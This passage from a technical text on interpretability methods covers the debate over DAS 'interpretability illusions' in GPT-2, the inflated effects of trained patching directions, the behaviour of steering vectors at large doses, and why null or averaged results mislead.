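Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In each test sentence, two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere together, and then John gives something to the other person. The model has to predict the last word, "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups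 of heads but contributes little.

The experiment used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, and a patch succeeded if it moved the model toward the wrong name. In the table, a reduction above 100% means that the patched model tended to prefer the wrong name.

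| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the logit gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction inside the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the block's internal activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that three name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
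| The whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The block's internal activations have 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations cannot affect the output. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, and replacing all the activations slightly helped the model to give the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The effect is therefore poor evidence that the block learned to handle name order.

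The residual direction, by contrast, had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most changes the later heads' choice between the names, and it kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part those heads ignore. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything a later layer reads at a token position passes through it. This makes the error less likely for the vectors most steering studies use, but dormant directions can exist in the residual stream too.

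### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same removal test to $(0,0,1)$, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. Its component along the output weights is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with this component moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect, so by this test the faithful direction would count as illusory too.

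The same calculation for $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ leaves 40%, so the misleading direction would score higher on this test than the faithful one. Rescaling the remaining component to length one restores the full effect for both directions, since both components point along $(0,2,1)$. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The removal test therefore can't identify a faithful direction by itself. Makelov and colleagues note that which direction is misleading in the toy network depends partly on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the hidden units can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal.

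Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they point out that the logit measure can show a large effect even when the model's answers stay the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the gap between the two names without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the gap is a lot for one component when several contribute to the same signal.

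The two groups largely agree about the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own replication, patching a residual direction changed about 70% of answers, while patching one inside the feed-forward block changed 4%. They disagree about what an effect through such a route means. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about the network's structure that a good method should find. The block might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, and the patch would change only one. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible because, by their argument, nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components would contain such a pair. They also concede that nobody has satisfactorily defined the true explanation of a model's behaviour.

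Intervening on one direction can change a model's choice even when replacing the whole activation at the same location does not. In that case, the effect shows that an experimenter can steer the model with that direction, but it is weak evidence about how the model normally chooses.

### Directions trained to have a large effect

Training can also exaggerate the effect of a direction that the model does use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses whole-state replacement as the reference, since it involves no training and transfers exactly what the other run produced.

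Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' states and $n$ the gradient of the output margin. To first order, replacing the whole state changes the margin by $n\cdot\Delta$, and patching along a unit vector $r$ changes it by

$$(n\cdot r)(r\cdot\Delta).$$

For a full set of perpendicular unit vectors, these effects add up to $n\cdot\Delta$. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together move the output back. If $\theta$ is the angle between $n$ and $\Delta$, and is less than 90°, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

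$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

Patching along the direction halfway between $n$ and $\Delta$ has the largest effect. This direction overlaps with $\Delta$, so the patch transfers part of the difference between the prompts, and it overlaps with $n$, the direction in which the output is most sensitive. In the copying network, the angle $\theta$ between $n$ and $\Delta$ satisfies $\cos\theta=1/\sqrt{10}$, and patching along the best direction has 2.08 times the effect of patching the whole state. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ only matches the whole-state effect. The larger effect doesn't mean that the best direction isolates the input more cleanly than the third unit does.

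Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained DAS to make the other prompt's answer as probable as possible at the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has the same effect as replacing the prompt. The trained direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, with a median ratio of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model. When they instead trained from the same starting points to match the whole state's effect, the result was within 3.0% of it in the median case, so the training objective accounts for most of the excess.

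At earlier layers of six small models, intervening on the trained direction had significantly more effect than replacing the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one movie review, replacing the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by about a tenth of the full difference between the prompts, while intervening on the trained direction moved it by 0.86 of that difference. Keeping the later attention patterns as they were in the original run reduced this effect to 0.09, so the direction had worked mostly by making later positions attend more to the verb.

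At 4,300 locations, intervening on the direction had an effect, but replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of the direction's effects at these locations were small, with a median of 4% of the difference between the prompts.

Difference-in-means directions, which involve no such training, mostly avoided the problem. Outside the name-copying tasks, their summed effect inside the network was 0.88 times that of the whole state. The direction halfway between the difference in means and the average gradient also involved no training, but its effect was 2.11 times that of the whole state.

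### A check, and its results on published directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose measuring the whole state's effect at the same location, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence. They then propose reporting the trained direction's effect as a multiple of the larger of these two effects. If the multiple is reliably above one, the excess should not count as stronger evidence about the location. If the whole state has no detectable effect, success with a trained direction should not count as evidence that the model uses the location. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed to see which route the effect takes.

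They applied the comparison to CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts by the size of their effects. DAS leads that ranking, with scores typically two to three times those of whole-state replacement. A bug in the released code swapped two token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state replacement in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. DAS kept its lead on the affected tasks after the bug was fixed. However, whole-state replacement had about the same effect at the locations DAS chose as at its own best locations, so the lead doesn't show that DAS finds better locations. The benchmark's account of where one model processes words such as "ever" held up.

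A sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues (2024) had trained in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% on a scale where replacing the whole state scores 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz's repetition gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may not exceed that of replacing the whole state. In Makelov and colleagues' table, the residual direction they considered faithful does have a larger effect than replacing the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. An inflated effect is therefore compatible with the model using the direction. In the tool-choice experiments, by contrast, the component along the steering direction had less effect than the full patch.

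These numbers apply to patching in base models. Steering has no natural equivalent of the whole-state reference because the experimenter chooses the size of the change.

### What a large dose does

At the last layer, the effect of a very large dose follows directly from the normalisation. Adding $\alpha v$ to the final state $h$ gives the logits

$$z_t(\alpha)=\sqrt d\,\frac{\bar u_t\cdot(h+\alpha v)}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}.$$

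Divide the numerator and denominator by $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, $h/\alpha$ shrinks to zero, and

$$z_t(\alpha)\rightarrow\sqrt d\,\frac{\bar u_t\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The formula no longer includes the original state, so the output depends only on how well the vector aligns with each token's row, and every prompt gets the same answer.

This example again uses a steering vector of length 50, a final state of length 200 perpendicular to it, and a Yes-minus-No row difference of length 2. The model has 4,096 dimensions and prefers "No" by 3 logits. The table shows the gap for a steering vector whose cosine with the row difference is 0.05 and for one whose cosine is 1/64, which is typical of a random vector that happens to favour "Yes".

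| Strength $\alpha$ | Gap, cosine 0.05 | Gap, cosine 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −1.4 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Even a random vector can make "Yes" more likely than "No" if it is added at a large enough strength. So if a direction flips an answer at some strength, that is almost no evidence that it matters to the choice.

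Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when a researcher adds the vector at an earlier layer and at every position. Each later block normalises its input, so its output stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. The added vector keeps growing with $\alpha$ and eventually outweighs everything else in the residual stream. At a strength of 200, an "evil" vector made words such as "murderous" and "destruction" likely, and a "joy" vector did the same for "happiness" and "laughter". These words show which tokens the vector favours directly and aren't evidence that the model has become evil or joyful.

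Large doses are particularly misleading when separating decision directions from token directions. A decision direction acts through the later layers, whose contribution stays bounded as the dose grows. If the direction is perpendicular to the Yes-minus-No difference, the gap between the two words therefore tends to zero. The limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't depend on the answer format. In a format test at a very large dose, every vector will look like a token direction or seem to have no effect.

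Small doses are more informative because the intended effect and the damage grow at different rates. Near zero, the change in the margin is proportional to the dose $\alpha$. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the rise in loss on ordinary text is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so halving a small dose halves the effect but cuts the damage to a quarter. In their measurements on a million tokens of web text, the loss also follows a U-shaped curve around zero, then levels off at large doses, where the output no longer depends on the text.

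They suggest discarding strengths at which a few tokens take most of the probability or the prompt stops affecting the output, then choosing among the rest with a limit on the loss. For a claim of decision-relevance, the whole curve of effect against strength is more useful than the best strength. The curve should include negative strengths and random vectors of the same length, and it should mark how far the model's own states vary along the direction, as Jang and colleagues did by measuring strength in standard deviations. An effect that begins only far outside that range may come from a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

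### When no effect does not mean no role

Keeping the strength low creates the opposite risk. In the table, a strength of 1 halves the model's preference for "No" but changes no answers, so a researcher who counts only changed answers would record a failure. Measuring the margin as well avoids this error.

Removing a direction can also fail to change the output because the model has a substitute. Suppose two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 when the model is going to comply and both 0 when it is going to refuse, and a later layer computes the margin

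$$m=\min(a+b,\,1)-0.5 .$$

In a complying state, setting either $a$ or $b$ alone to zero leaves the margin at 0.5, but setting both to zero changes it to −0.5. Removing one coordinate at a time would therefore make each look irrelevant, even though raising either one makes a refusing model comply. This may be why removing a detection direction for invented entities changed so little in Gemma 2 2B. The substitute can also be inactive until the researcher intervenes. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that later components can start to compensate when an earlier one is removed.

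Sometimes the output changes only when several parts change together. If the margin is $a+b-1.5$ and both $a$ and $b$ are 0 in a refusing state, changing only $a$ to 1 doesn't produce compliance, but changing both does. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that patching a trained direction in any single attention head of layer 8 changed no answers in the name task. Patching a direction across the two most important heads changed fewer than 20% of answers, and patching one in the attention block's combined output changed about 48%.

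The layer and position matter just as much. In the same experiments, a direction at the last token changed about 11% of answers just before layer 8 and about 70% just after it, while directions at earlier tokens had almost no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz's two versions of a movie review differed in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the state at only one of these words in layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as replacing both, because the other word still carried the original sentiment. Their reference replaces at most two parts of a sentence, so it would also miss an effect that needs three.

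A null result needs a *positive control*, an intervention of the same kind that is known to work at that layer, position and strength. Han and colleagues included one and drew no conclusion when it failed. Even if the control works, a researcher can rule out only effects large enough for the experiment to detect, along the directions it tested.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Averaging over prompts can hide a strong effect or make an inconsistent one look consistent. If a vector raises the margin by 4 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 4 on the others, its average effect is zero, although it strongly affects every answer. If it raises the margin by 4 on 70% of the prompts and lowers it by 4 on the other 30%, the average is +1.6, which looks like a modest but consistent increase.

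*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering effects vary widely between prompts and are unreliable for many behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training states pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of states were better separated along the vector. A plausible explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. If so, failure on some prompts would show that the vector is a poor summary of the behaviour, but the model might still represent the choice in another form.

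Vectors built from differently worded prompts also pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. A low cosine similarity to a working vector is therefore no reason to dismiss another candidate.

Some of the variation may come from the strength of the intervention. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so one fixed strength can be too weak for one prompt and past the peak for another. Reporting the effect for each prompt at several strengths helps distinguish a badly chosen strength from a direction whose effect really reverses.
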